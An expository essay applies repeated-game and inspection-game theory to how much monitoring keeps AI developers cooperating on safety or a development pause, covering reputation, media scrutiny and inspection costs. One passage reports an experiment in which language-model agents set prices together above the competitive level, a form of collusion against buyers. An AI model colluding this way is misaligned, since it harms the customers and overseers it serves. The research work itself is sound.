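# How much monitoring sustains cooperation among AI developers whose reputations are visible

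## The problem and the simplest monitoring threshold

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. Each developer decides for itself how long to test a model before release, how well to guard it against theft, and when to delay. This safety work costs money and takes time, and the lost time often hurts more. So a developer may want the whole industry to work carefully and still gain by quietly doing less itself. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea to AI companies and argues that competition can push each of them to invest less in safety than all of them would like.

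The problem became topical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that the heads of several rival firms voiced support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort on the necessary tools. But they note that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

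Whether such restraint can last depends partly on what developers can find out about one another. Monitoring here means any process that produces evidence about what a developer did, from press reports to resident inspectors. Some monitoring happens without any agreement, because releases, safety reports, leaks and accidents create a public record of each developer that others can act on. This record is the developer's visible reputation. Game theory offers a precise way to ask how much more monitoring cooperation needs, and in the simplest case a short formula gives the answer.

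### A single round

Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed on a level of safety work. In each period, say a year, each developer either keeps to the agreement (cooperation) or does less than it promised, openly or in secret (defection). The set-up also fits an agreement about pace, where defection means advancing faster than agreed.

Four payoffs describe the round. A developer that defects while the other cooperates gets T, for temptation. If both cooperate, each gets R. If both defect, each gets P, which will serve below as the punishment payoff. A developer that cooperates alone gets S. When T > R > P > S, the round is a prisoner's dilemma. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates of the industry, it looks like this (A's payoff first):

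| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1, when they could have earned 3 by cooperating. Monitoring doesn't change this, because evidence of a defection arrives when neither has any decisions left to make.

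The assumed order of the payoffs could be wrong for AI. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is not always worth much, because latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market they understand better. If the advantage of speed is small enough, T drops below R and the dilemma disappears. They also assume, as a kind of worst case, that companies are motivated only by profit, though they do not believe this.

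### Repetition and punishment

Developers meet repeatedly, so each has something to lose. The amount depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight a developer puts on the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now.

Impatience and any chance that the game will stop both lower δ. Experimenters use random stopping to create long relationships in a laboratory. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) ended each game with probability 0.1 after every round, which puts δ at 0.9 for a player who cares only about total winnings. For an AI developer, the corresponding risks would include bankruptcy or a rival's lead so large that later rounds no longer matter. Askell and colleagues argue that with very rapid progress, responsible development may resemble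 a one-round game, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

Punishment is any action by the others that leaves a developer worse off after it is found to have defected. The simplest version is called grim trigger. Both developers cooperate until either is found to have defected, after which both defect forever and each earns P instead of R in every period. The rule is harsh and hurts the punisher too, but it is credible. Once A expects B to defect in every remaining period, A earns P by defecting and S by cooperating, and P is larger.

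A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither developer gains by changing its strategy alone. The monitoring threshold is the lowest level of monitoring at which cooperation is an equilibrium. Reaching it does not guarantee cooperation, because "always defect" is an equilibrium at any level of monitoring. If each developer expects the other to defect, both will defect. S will not appear in the formula for the threshold, but it matters here because the more a developer stands to lose by cooperating alone, the surer it must be that its rival will cooperate before it starts.

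There is some experimental evidence that people in a race answer defection with defection. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. The result is exploratory, since the researchers turned to it after their pre-registered hypotheses had failed, and the participants were individuals, not firms with boards and investors. Still, it fits the assumption that players respond to what they see others do. It also suggests a drawback, because responding this way can turn a single unsafe choice into further unsafe choices in later rounds.

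### What a developer can see

A player using grim trigger needs information about the other player's actions to know when to start punishing. Under perfect monitoring, each player sees exactly what the other did, while under imperfect monitoring, players see only a signal that may be wrong or missing. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, the signal matched the true action 90% of the time.

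Imperfect monitoring is public when everyone sees the same signals and private when each player sees its own. Suppose a former employee of A tells B, in confidence, that A skipped a promised test, and B cuts its own safety work in response. A doesn't know what B heard, so the cut looks like an unprovoked defection. If the finding had been public, both would have known that B was punishing A, and why. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori 2001) traces the mathematical difficulty of the private case to this lack of common information. Cartels seem to have understood the practical problem. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on producers of citric acid, lysine and vitamins, who went to great lengths to make their sales figures known to all cartel members.

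The difficulty may be smaller in practice than in theory. In the same experiment, players cooperated about as often under private monitoring as under the other two kinds, although in theory they would need very intricate strategies to do so. But the experiment used two players and a signal of known accuracy, which are easier conditions than any AI developers face.

A visible reputation is a form of imperfect public monitoring. It can sustain cooperation only if a defection leaves a trace, someone reads the trace correctly and attributes it to the right developer, and rivals, customers, staff or governments then penalize that developer. Attribution is easy with two developers, since each knows its own conduct, and harder with more.

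A simulation in *Trust or Check?* (2026) illustrates how the last links can fail. Simulated users of AI systems could check on the systems' creators, but checking could reduce the users' payoff. When it didn't, the creators learned to cooperate. As the reduction grew, more users learned to adopt the systems without checking, even though the evidence was still available, and the creators cooperated less often.

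### The threshold

Let the detection probability q be the chance that a defection in one period leads to a public finding against the developer. Assume for now that developers that cooperate never receive a finding (false alarms raise the requirement) and that punishment is permanent once it starts.

A developer that receives x in every period, from now on, values that stream at x + δx + δ²x + …, which adds up to x/(1−δ). Cooperating forever is therefore worth

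R/(1−δ).

Now let the developer defect once, in secret, and go back to cooperating if nothing happens. It gets T today. From the next period on, it gets P forever with probability q, or R forever with probability 1−q. Defection is worth

T + δ[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−δ).

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiply both sides by 1−δ, collect the terms, and what remains is

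δq(R−P) ≥ (1−δ)(T−R).

Dividing by δ(R−P) gives the threshold:

**q ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / (δ(R−P)).**

Checking a single defection is enough. A developer that defects without being detected faces the same choice in the next period, so if defecting once does not benefit it, defecting repeatedly does not either.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for two sellers trying to keep prices above the competitive level. Buyers would prefer this cooperation to fail, but the four payoffs have the same order. The condition is a minimum level of patience, δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−R + q(R−P)), which rearranges into the formula above. In this version, each seller is restrained by the accuracy q of the other seller's information, so better information about its rivals does not give a developer more reason to cooperate.

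With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a developer gains 2 from one defection, and punishment lowers its payoff by 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, that permanent loss has a present value of 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, so the detection probability q need only be 2/18, or 0.11, to deter defection. At δ = 0.6, the loss has a present value of 3, and q must be at least 2/3, or 0.67. At δ = 0.5, the present value is exactly 2, so detection must be certain. Below δ = 0.5, the loss is smaller than the gain, so no level of monitoring is enough.

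The next table varies the payoffs one at a time. All of its entries are illustrative arithmetic from the formula.

| δ | Smaller temptation (T=4, R=3, P=1) | Base case (T=5, R=3, P=1) | Milder punishment (T=5, R=3, P=2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | no q suffices |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no q suffices |

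The amount of monitoring needed to sustain cooperation therefore depends on how patient the developers are, how tempting defection is and how much punishment hurts. With the same inspection technology, the required q ranges from 0.03 to above 1, where even perfect monitoring would not be enough. Disagreements about whether AI developers need inspectors are often really about one of these three factors.

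Leaving a detected defection unpunished has the same effect as failing to detect it. If only half of all findings lead to any punishment, the required q doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22 at δ = 0.9, and from 0.67 to 1.33 at δ = 0.6, which is impossible because q cannot exceed 1.

A detection probability means very little without the length of its period, because q is a chance per period. A δ of 0.9 per year is about 0.974 per quarter, which gives a quarterly threshold of about 0.027 in the base case. Over four quarters, that adds up to a chance of about 0.10, close to the yearly threshold of 0.11.

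How far does the lesson depend on this particular game? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a much more general limit for repeated games with imperfect monitoring, public or private:

deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

Detectability measures how strongly a deviation shifts the odds of the signals, and payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff fluctuates during play. The theorem assumes that every signal can occur whatever the players do, so it does not cover the error-free alarm of the simple formula. The trade-off is still of the same kind, because patience and good monitoring can each make up for a lack of the other. But if detectability is very small relative to 1−δ, play stays close to what a single round would produce, whatever punishments the players design.

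An experiment by Keppo and colleagues gives some support for the direction of these effects. They had AI agents built on a language model set prices against each other, with ten runs per condition. Two patient agents with full information settled about 22 percent above the competitive price. The margin fell to 7 percent when one of them could no longer see its rival's past prices, and it was 10 percent when one agent was patient and the other cared only about the present. Two agents that cared only about the present priced competitively. These agents were given their time horizon in a prompt, so the percentages are not estimates for AI companies.

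Three positions on AI developers start from this threshold. The first is that visible reputation is enough, because developers expect to deal with one another, and with customers and governments, for long enough that even a modest chance of exposure outweighs the gain from defecting. The second is that the public record misses too much, so agreements need inspection. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that inspection can deter violations of a pause agreed between two rival states even at detection rates far below 100%. The third is that the outcome depends on stakes and speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing, or development at full speed, is the equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low enough, while pacing survives and racing does not when the risk is high enough. They also find that the longer progress stays hidden, the harder pacing is to sustain.

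## The case that visible reputation is enough

A developer that breaks an agreement must still deal with people it did not cheat, including customers, recruits, investors, governments and other developers. If these third parties can all see what it did, they can punish it without inspections. Customers can buy elsewhere, recruits can turn down its job offers, and governments can write stricter rules.

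Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave an early version of this argument in 2019. Drawing on the economics of product safety, they argued that buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and that its maker also loses reputation and risks lawsuits and tighter regulation. A company that expects to face the same customers and regulators for years therefore has its own reasons to invest in safety. Reputation also affects trust between developers, since what a company reveals about its plans and conduct can make others more confident that it will cooperate, and more willing to cooperate in return. This trust can build on itself as developers respond to each other's visible restraint, but it can also unravel if a visible breach gives them a reason to stop.

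In three cases, publicity was enough to change what a large company did. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recall in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* that Google adjusted an AI search feature in 2024 after social media and the press spread its suggestion to put glue on pizza. Apple apologised and changed its practice after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. After an investigation by Vox, OpenAI removed contract clauses that barred departing employees from disparaging it. But these are all failures that somebody discovered, so we can infer little from them about how many stay hidden.

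### Punishment by third parties

Economists call the general problem community enforcement. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies a population whose members change partners over time. The victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so someone else has to punish the defector. Kandori found two ways for self-interested players to cooperate under these conditions, and they require very different amounts of information.

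One way to sustain cooperation is to give every player a public label, such as a reputation or a licence. *Community enforcement using modal actions* (Jindani, 2019) describes a label that shows for how many more periods others should punish the player, so a player in good standing has a label of zero. Anyone who meets a defector can see from the label that they should punish it. A partner who fails to do so also receives a nonzero label, and others then punish that partner. Cooperation resumes when the defector's punishment ends. Kandori proved that, with such labels, a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if its members are patient enough, a kind of result that game theorists call a folk theorem.

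An observer can tell from the label whether a defection was a punishment or a breach, because whoever issued the label has already made that judgment. An observer with only a list of past actions would have to know what the other player did earlier, and perhaps what that player was responding to.

In Kandori's other construction, players know only what happened in their own encounters. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on it defects against everyone. A single defection spreads from partner to partner, at most doubling the number of defectors each period, until it reaches the whole population. The prospect of having nobody left to exploit deters players from defecting in the first place. This contagion requires no records, but it punishes innocent players along with the original defector, and Jindani notes that one mistake is enough to end cooperation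 permanently.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made contagion less fragile. If all players can see a public random event, such as a lottery draw, they can treat one result as the signal to stop punishing and return to cooperation together. Choosing a rarer result makes the punishment longer. Ellison showed that contagion can work without excessive patience and that it survives small amounts of noise with little loss of efficiency. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, went further and proved a folk theorem for anonymous players who have no records and cannot communicate.

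Visible reputations still matter because the results showing that cooperation can survive without any records assume that every player is rational. One player who defects whatever the others do will keep restarting the contagion of defection. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) allows for some players who never cooperate and finds that cooperation among anonymous players becomes impossible in large groups, under a technical assumption about how many such players there may be. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the field, argues that community enforcement instead needs personal sanctions, backed by extensive information and communication.

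For AI developers, this favours public records over contagion. One company could easily have no intention of ever holding back, and a system in which its conduct discredited every other developer would not last long. The small number of frontier developers also helps. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe the threat of exclusion as a powerful support for cooperation in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately. Frontier developers, however, work in private.

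### Who keeps the record

Kandori assumed that some clearinghouse would recognise defections and update the labels. According to Jindani, Kandori said that how this would happen in practice was perhaps the most important question his paper left unanswered.

On eBay, Wolitzky explains, a cheated buyer can leave a bad rating, and buyers who have never dealt with the seller then stay away. Many studies have found that such ratings work. One known weakness is that a seller with a bad record can leave and return under a new name, so punishment can never make the seller worse off than a newcomer. A frontier developer would find this harder, because it can't easily hide its staff, models and data centres behind a new name.

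Fear of retaliation is a more relevant weakness. Wolitzky cites work by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels on eBay transactions in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to rate buyers soon after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. A cheated buyer thus had reason to keep quiet, and in 2008 eBay moved to a system that rates only sellers. An AI developer's employees and business partners may know far more than the public, and they too can have a lot to lose by speaking.

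Developers also write part of their own record, in safety reports and announcements. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) considers players who decide whether to disclose signals about their past actions, and proves an "anti-folk theorem" that cooperation fails when players are sufficiently long-lived. This is a problem for the reputational argument, which usually treats a long future as the main reason to behave well. Unlike Pei's players, however, AI developers are not anonymous, and their releases, leaks and accidents also enter the record whether or not they want them to.

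Jindani proposes a way to do without a clearinghouse. If each player deals with several partners at a time, observers can compare its actions with what most players did in the same period and punish whoever differed. In a prisoner's dilemma example, they need to look back only one period. Similarly, if every AI developer but one published its test results before a release, the exception would stand out, and customers would not need to know what responsible testing involves. But customers could not detect a problem this way if all developers lowered their standards together, which is what a safety agreement is supposed to prevent.

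### How many partners must know

A public record also needs readers, and *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) derives a simple condition for how many. Indirect reciprocity means treating people according to how they have treated others.

Players meet at random and can help one another. Helping costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, with b larger than c. Suppose that everyone helps except when they know that the other player has refused to help in the past, and let k be the chance that a player knows a partner's record. A player who always helps gives once for every time it receives, and so earns b − c. A player who never helps pays nothing, and it still receives b from partners who don't know its record. These make up a share 1 − k of the total, so it earns (1 − k)b. Helping is the better policy if

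b − c > (1 − k)b,

which simplifies to

**k > c/b.**

If helping costs 1 and is worth 5, more than one partner in five must know the record.

This requirement is much stricter than the threshold in the previous section. The same payoffs correspond to T = 5, R = 4 and P = 0, and at δ = 0.9 the earlier formula gives a detection probability of only 0.03. The two numbers measure different things. The earlier formula assumes that a single finding reaches everyone and the punishment never stops, so a defector that escapes detection this year could still lose everything next year. Here each partner either knows about the defection or doesn't, and a defector can keep exploiting those who don't know indefinitely. Probably the best argument for visible reputation is that defections don't need to be detected very often if findings are public and people remember them.

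### The press as a monitor

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues apply indirect reciprocity to AI. Their model has two populations, developers and users, and in each round one user meets one developer. The developer has built either a safe product, at an extra cost c, or an unsafe one. If the user adopts the product, the developer gains b whether or not it is safe. The user gains g from a safe product and loses h from an unsafe one, and h is larger than g.

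Users cannot see whether a product is safe. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow the media. Good media investigate the developer and judge it correctly with probability a, and the user pays m for this service. Bad media are free but no better than a coin toss. The payoffs, with the notation slightly changed, are:

| User's strategy | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe | User, if product is safe | User, if product is unsafe |
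|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | −c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopt | b − c | b | g | −h |
| Follow bad media | b/2 − c | b/2 | g/2 | −h/2 |
| Follow good media | ab − c | (1−a)b | ag − m | −(1−a)h − m |

In the first three rows, the developer is worse off by c if it builds safely, because these users behave the same way whatever it does. Only the last row offers any reward for safety. A user who follows good media adopts a safe product with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a, so being safe is worth (2a − 1)b to the developer, before the cost. If a share x of users follow good media, safety pays when

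x(2a − 1)b > c.

Solving for accuracy gives the threshold:

**a > 1/2 + c/(2xb).**

Suppose safety costs the developer a fifth of what adoption is worth to it, so c = 0.2b. If all users follow good media, the media must be right more than 60 percent of the time. This threshold rises to 70 percent if only half of users follow them and 90 percent if a quarter do. If a fifth or fewer do, no accuracy is high enough. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real market. When the media never err, the condition becomes x > c/b, which is Nowak and Sigmund's result with the share of informed users in place of k.

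An accuracy of 60 or 70 percent is a modest requirement, which makes the model attractive to anyone who doubts the need for inspectors. But the model depends on users acting on what they read, and evidence from outside the model is needed to establish whether customers and investors punish companies this way.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then let both populations evolve, with strategies spreading when they earned more than average. With an accuracy of 0.9 and b at 0.4, cooperation broke down once the cost of safety exceeded about 0.25. The formula would allow a cost of up to 0.32 if every user followed good media, so a lower limit makes sense when some do not. As the cost of safety or information rose, the media had to be more accurate to sustain cooperation.

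Cooperation also broke down when the price of good media exceeded about 0.35, but this limit looks too high. With g = 0.4 and h = 0.8, which the researchers use in several simulations, a price above about 0.21 is not worth paying no matter how many developers are unsafe. The cooperation they found at higher prices may partly reflect how long losing strategies take to disappear.

The starting point also mattered. In one pair of simulations, all four user strategies began with equal shares, and the cost of safety was half the benefit of adoption. When 50 percent of developers were safe at the start, safe development fluctuated but persisted. When 45 percent were safe, it collapsed, and eventually no user adopted anything. By the formula, safety is worthwhile here only if more than 62 percent of users follow good media, and only 25 percent did at first. The outcome therefore depended on whether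 enough users switched to good media before the safe developers disappeared.

Of more than a million combinations of starting shares, 38.6 percent ended in full defection. The average cooperation rate, which counts users as well as developers, was 0.54. Small simulated populations did better because occasional random changes of strategy allowed them to recover even when every developer was unsafe at the start.

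### Why monitoring erodes

Users have no reason to pay for information when developers behave well. If every developer is safe, a user who adopts everything earns g, while a user who follows good media earns only ag − m, because this user pays for the service and sometimes avoids a safe product on bad advice. With an accuracy of 0.9, a price of 0.05 and the same g and h as before, the payoff table implies that good media are worth following only when between about 12 and 70 percent of developers are unsafe. Below that range it is better to adopt everything, and above it to adopt nothing.

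So full cooperation cannot last in this model. In the simulations of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, users first turn to good media, and developers become safe. Users then stop paying for information and adopt everything. This lets unsafe developers spread and harm users until information is worth buying again. If something similar happens with AI developers, a long period without incidents would be weak evidence that reputation is working, because people also stop checking during such periods.

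In *Trust or Check?*, developers also cooperated less as checking became more costly. Each user deals repeatedly with one developer. Some users check in every round and leave after an unsafe product. Others check only a quarter of the time once they have seen three safe rounds. At a checking cost of 0.5, when a safe product was worth 4 to the user, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, developers took advantage of the many users who did not check, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

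These simulations include an official penalty for unsafe products, so they do not test reputation alone. But the penalty was only 0.1 and safety cost 0.5, so most of the pressure on developers must have come from users. The payoffs suggest that a minority of vigilant users can be enough. Over ten rounds, an unsafe developer earns an average of 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, and 0.39 from one who leaves after the first round. A safe developer earns 3.5 from both. If all the other users adopt without checking, building safely earns more once about 11 percent of users check.

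That minority is hard to keep in place when checking has a cost and never turns up a problem. *Trust or Check?* finds in its long-run analysis that safe and widely adopted AI is stable only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety. Once users have stopped checking, only the penalty deters developers. This is a serious objection to the claim that reputation is enough, because someone has to impose the penalty and needs evidence to do so.

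In both models, a developer's strategy is either safe or unsafe, so neither includes a developer that builds up a good record in order to exploit it later. If users check a quarter of the time, a given user would take four rounds on average, including the round of the check, to notice that a developer had become unsafe after earning their trust.

Making developers easier to check would help, and Askell and colleagues proposed several ways to do it. Developers could explain their release decisions, let outsiders visit their labs and pay people who find flaws in their systems. They wrote that such openness is critical if reputation is to stabilise cooperation. Rivals could increase their openness in steps, so that neither risks much at any one stage. Independent ratings of developers might spare users some of the checking.

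Even so, Askell and colleagues did not claim that reputation would be sufficient. Consumers can't evaluate the safety of complex AI models for themselves, just as they can't evaluate aviation software. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that is dangerous if a failure may be catastrophic or irreversible. Companies also have weaker reasons to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only harm to the user of a product. A customer who wants a reliable chatbot has little reason to pay for news about how well its developer guards the underlying model against theft, because the victims of a theft would probably be other people.

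## The case for inspection that need not be near certain

A developer's public record consists mostly of what it releases and what goes wrong afterwards. Much of the conduct an agreement would cover happens before any release. A company that had promised to slow down could train a stronger model in its own data centre, use it only for its own research and release nothing for a year. Outsiders would need access to the company's chips, training records or staff to notice the breach.

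Inspectors would also miss some violations, but as we saw with the simple threshold, inspection can deter developers without being certain to catch them. Gan works out how much inspection a pause in AI development would need, and what it would cost.

### A pause between two rivals

Gan's model concerns two states, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. It is meant as a test for proposals such as Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Each state either keeps to the pause or secretly resumes development, which Gan calls a breakout. In the letters used earlier, the payoffs are:

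| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | T = 3.2 |
| Both pause | R = 2.5 |
| Both race | P = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S = 0.6 |

These numbers come from assumed payoffs and risks. Survival is worth 1 to each state and strategic control is worth 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Development lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each state therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.

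In the single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, monitoring achieved nothing because the evidence came too late. Gan's game is also a single round, but a breakout takes months to pay off. If a finding reaches the rival within this response window, of length w, the rival can resume its own development, and both states get the race payoff. The violator then loses the prize, so deterrence doesn't depend on punishment over a long future.

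Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that at least one arrives within the window is

q = 1 − e^(−mw).

A state that breaks out gets P with probability q and T otherwise. Complying is at least as good if R ≥ qP + (1−q)T, which gives

**q ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).**

With Gan's payoffs, this is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The figure is low because a successful breakout raises a state's payoff from the pause by only 0.7, while discovery lowers it by 1.5. Even a breakout with a 50 percent chance of success is worth only 2.1 on average.

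The condition requires a monitoring rate m of at least ln[(T−P)/(R−P)]/w, or 0.383/w. The follower's window w is 12 months at the start of the pause, so 0.032 findings per month are enough. At that rate, a finding would take about 31 months on average, far longer than the window.

The rival must also be willing to respond. After a finding, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. If racing were dangerous enough, waiting would be better, and a state could break out openly without provoking a response. Gan finds this problem when the game uses the risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat then becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement can hold only from that point until month 10.4.

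### What each side will pay

Monitoring costs each state 27m in Gan's example, and each can refuse to join. Since the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, which limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.056. If η is the price of one unit of monitoring, an agreement is possible only when some m satisfies

**ln[(T−P)/(R−P)]/w ≤ m ≤ (R−P)/η.**

At the start of the pause there is some room between the two bounds, but not much. Deterrence requires 0.032 findings per month, which costs 0.86, more than half of what each state gains from cooperating, so a detection rate that sounds low may still be expensive.

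### Deterring and preventing

At the deterrence threshold, an attempted breakout succeeds about 68 percent of the time. A rational state with exactly the assumed payoffs won't attempt one, but inspectors may have misjudged how much the state values control, or a faction may act without permission. For example, if a successful breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterrence would need a detection probability of 50 percent, and a system designed for 32 percent would not deter the state.

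Preventing breakouts takes much more monitoring than deterring them. Under Gan's formula, keeping a breakout's chance of success at or below β requires m ≥ ln(1/β)/w, where m is the number of findings per month and w is the window in months. For β = 10 percent and a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.19, six times the deterrence level. Monitoring at that rate would cost each state about 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from cooperation. Even if both states spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 51 percent of the time.

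The case for modest inspection is strongest for agreements where one undetected violation does limited damage. If a company skips one promised test, the others can probably tolerate a 68 percent chance of not detecting it, provided that companies rarely want to skip tests. They could not accept the same odds for a secret project that might end in a catastrophe.

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same choice between finding violations quickly and deterring them. The stated objective of international nuclear safeguards, cited in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". If inspectors assume that a violation will happen and only want to find it quickly, their best strategy depends on technical quantities such as the chance that a visit uncovers it. If they want to deter it, they also need to know what the other side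 stands to gain and lose. No instrument measures those payoffs, and the 32 percent in Gan's model also depends on assumed ones.

### How often to inspect

The study of such problems, known as inspection games, grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reports that it has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In a simple version, an inspector decides whether to visit a site while its operator decides whether to break the rules. Suppose for now that a visit always uncovers a violation. The operator would violate if the inspector never came and comply if the inspector always came, but then the visits would seem a waste of money. Neither policy is stable, so both sides end up choosing at random.

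In equilibrium, the inspector visits with a probability that leaves the operator indifferent between violating and complying. If the operator gains g from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, this probability is g/(g+b). With Gan's values of 0.7 for g and 1.5 for b, it is again 32 percent. A larger penalty lowers the number of visits needed, but it need not reduce violations, because an inspector who decides each period whether to visit will respond by visiting less. If a visit costs the inspector k and catching a violation is worth h, the inspector is indifferent about visiting when violations occur with probability k/h, whatever the penalty.

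An inspector can escape this trap by committing in advance to a random schedule. Von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that an inspector who commits to the same schedule it would otherwise have used can make the operator comply for as long as inspections remain. The commitment stops the inspector from relaxing when all seems well, without requiring more frequent visits. It also addresses the weakness in the simulations of media and users, where people stopped checking once developers behaved. An AI inspectorate would need a budget and a mandate that do not shrink after a few quiet years.

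The condition "as long as inspections remain" matters because, in von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the operator can count them. With one visit in twelve months and a penalty as large as the reward for a violation, the formula gives a 1 in 13 chance of a visit in the first month, 1 in 12 in the second if none has happened yet, and so on. After the visit, the operator can violate without risk for the rest of the year. A separate lottery each month would avoid this, but the inspector would not know its costs in advance. Remote surveillance that the operator cannot observe would also help, because the operator could not tell when it was safe to violate.

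The inspection schedule in von Stengel's solution does not depend on how many violations have already gone undetected, which is useful because an inspector would rarely know that number. Less realistically, the solution assumes that every well-timed visit succeeds. If a visit to a data centre had only an even chance of uncovering a forbidden training run, inspectors would have to visit in 64 percent of periods to reach Gan's 32 percent. If the chance were below 32 percent, even constant visits would not deter violations.

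### Why the requirement rises over time

During Gan's pause, both states stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Computing capacity doubles every six months. Research speeds up less than proportionally, so a secret project's potential pace doubles every year. The later a breakout starts, the less time the follower needs to catch up with the leader.

At first the follower needs 12 months, although it is only six months behind. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source dwindles as the follower gets closer. The table shows how Gan's example develops, with the leader's window fixed at 12 months.

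| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of detection throughout, but inspectors have less and less time to achieve it. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and the necessary monitoring costs as much as the states gain from cooperating. After that, both states would rather race than pay for inspections, even though inspections could still deter a breakout at month 24.

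If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. If a response takes two months to carry out, the agreement ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A verified promise by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both.

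Inspectors therefore can't use the same standard throughout the pause. Detecting a breakout ten months after it began is soon enough if it began on the first day. If it began a year into the pause, the follower would have caught up more than a month before inspectors detected it.

Rivals that are more alike have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two have equal capability, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats. Gan finds that an agreement between equals is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if gaining a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot start if gaining one takes six.

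### From states to companies

These dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan states that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Findings in the model are always true and public, so nobody accuses a state that complied. Each finding also costs inspectors the same amount, however hard the violator works to hide.

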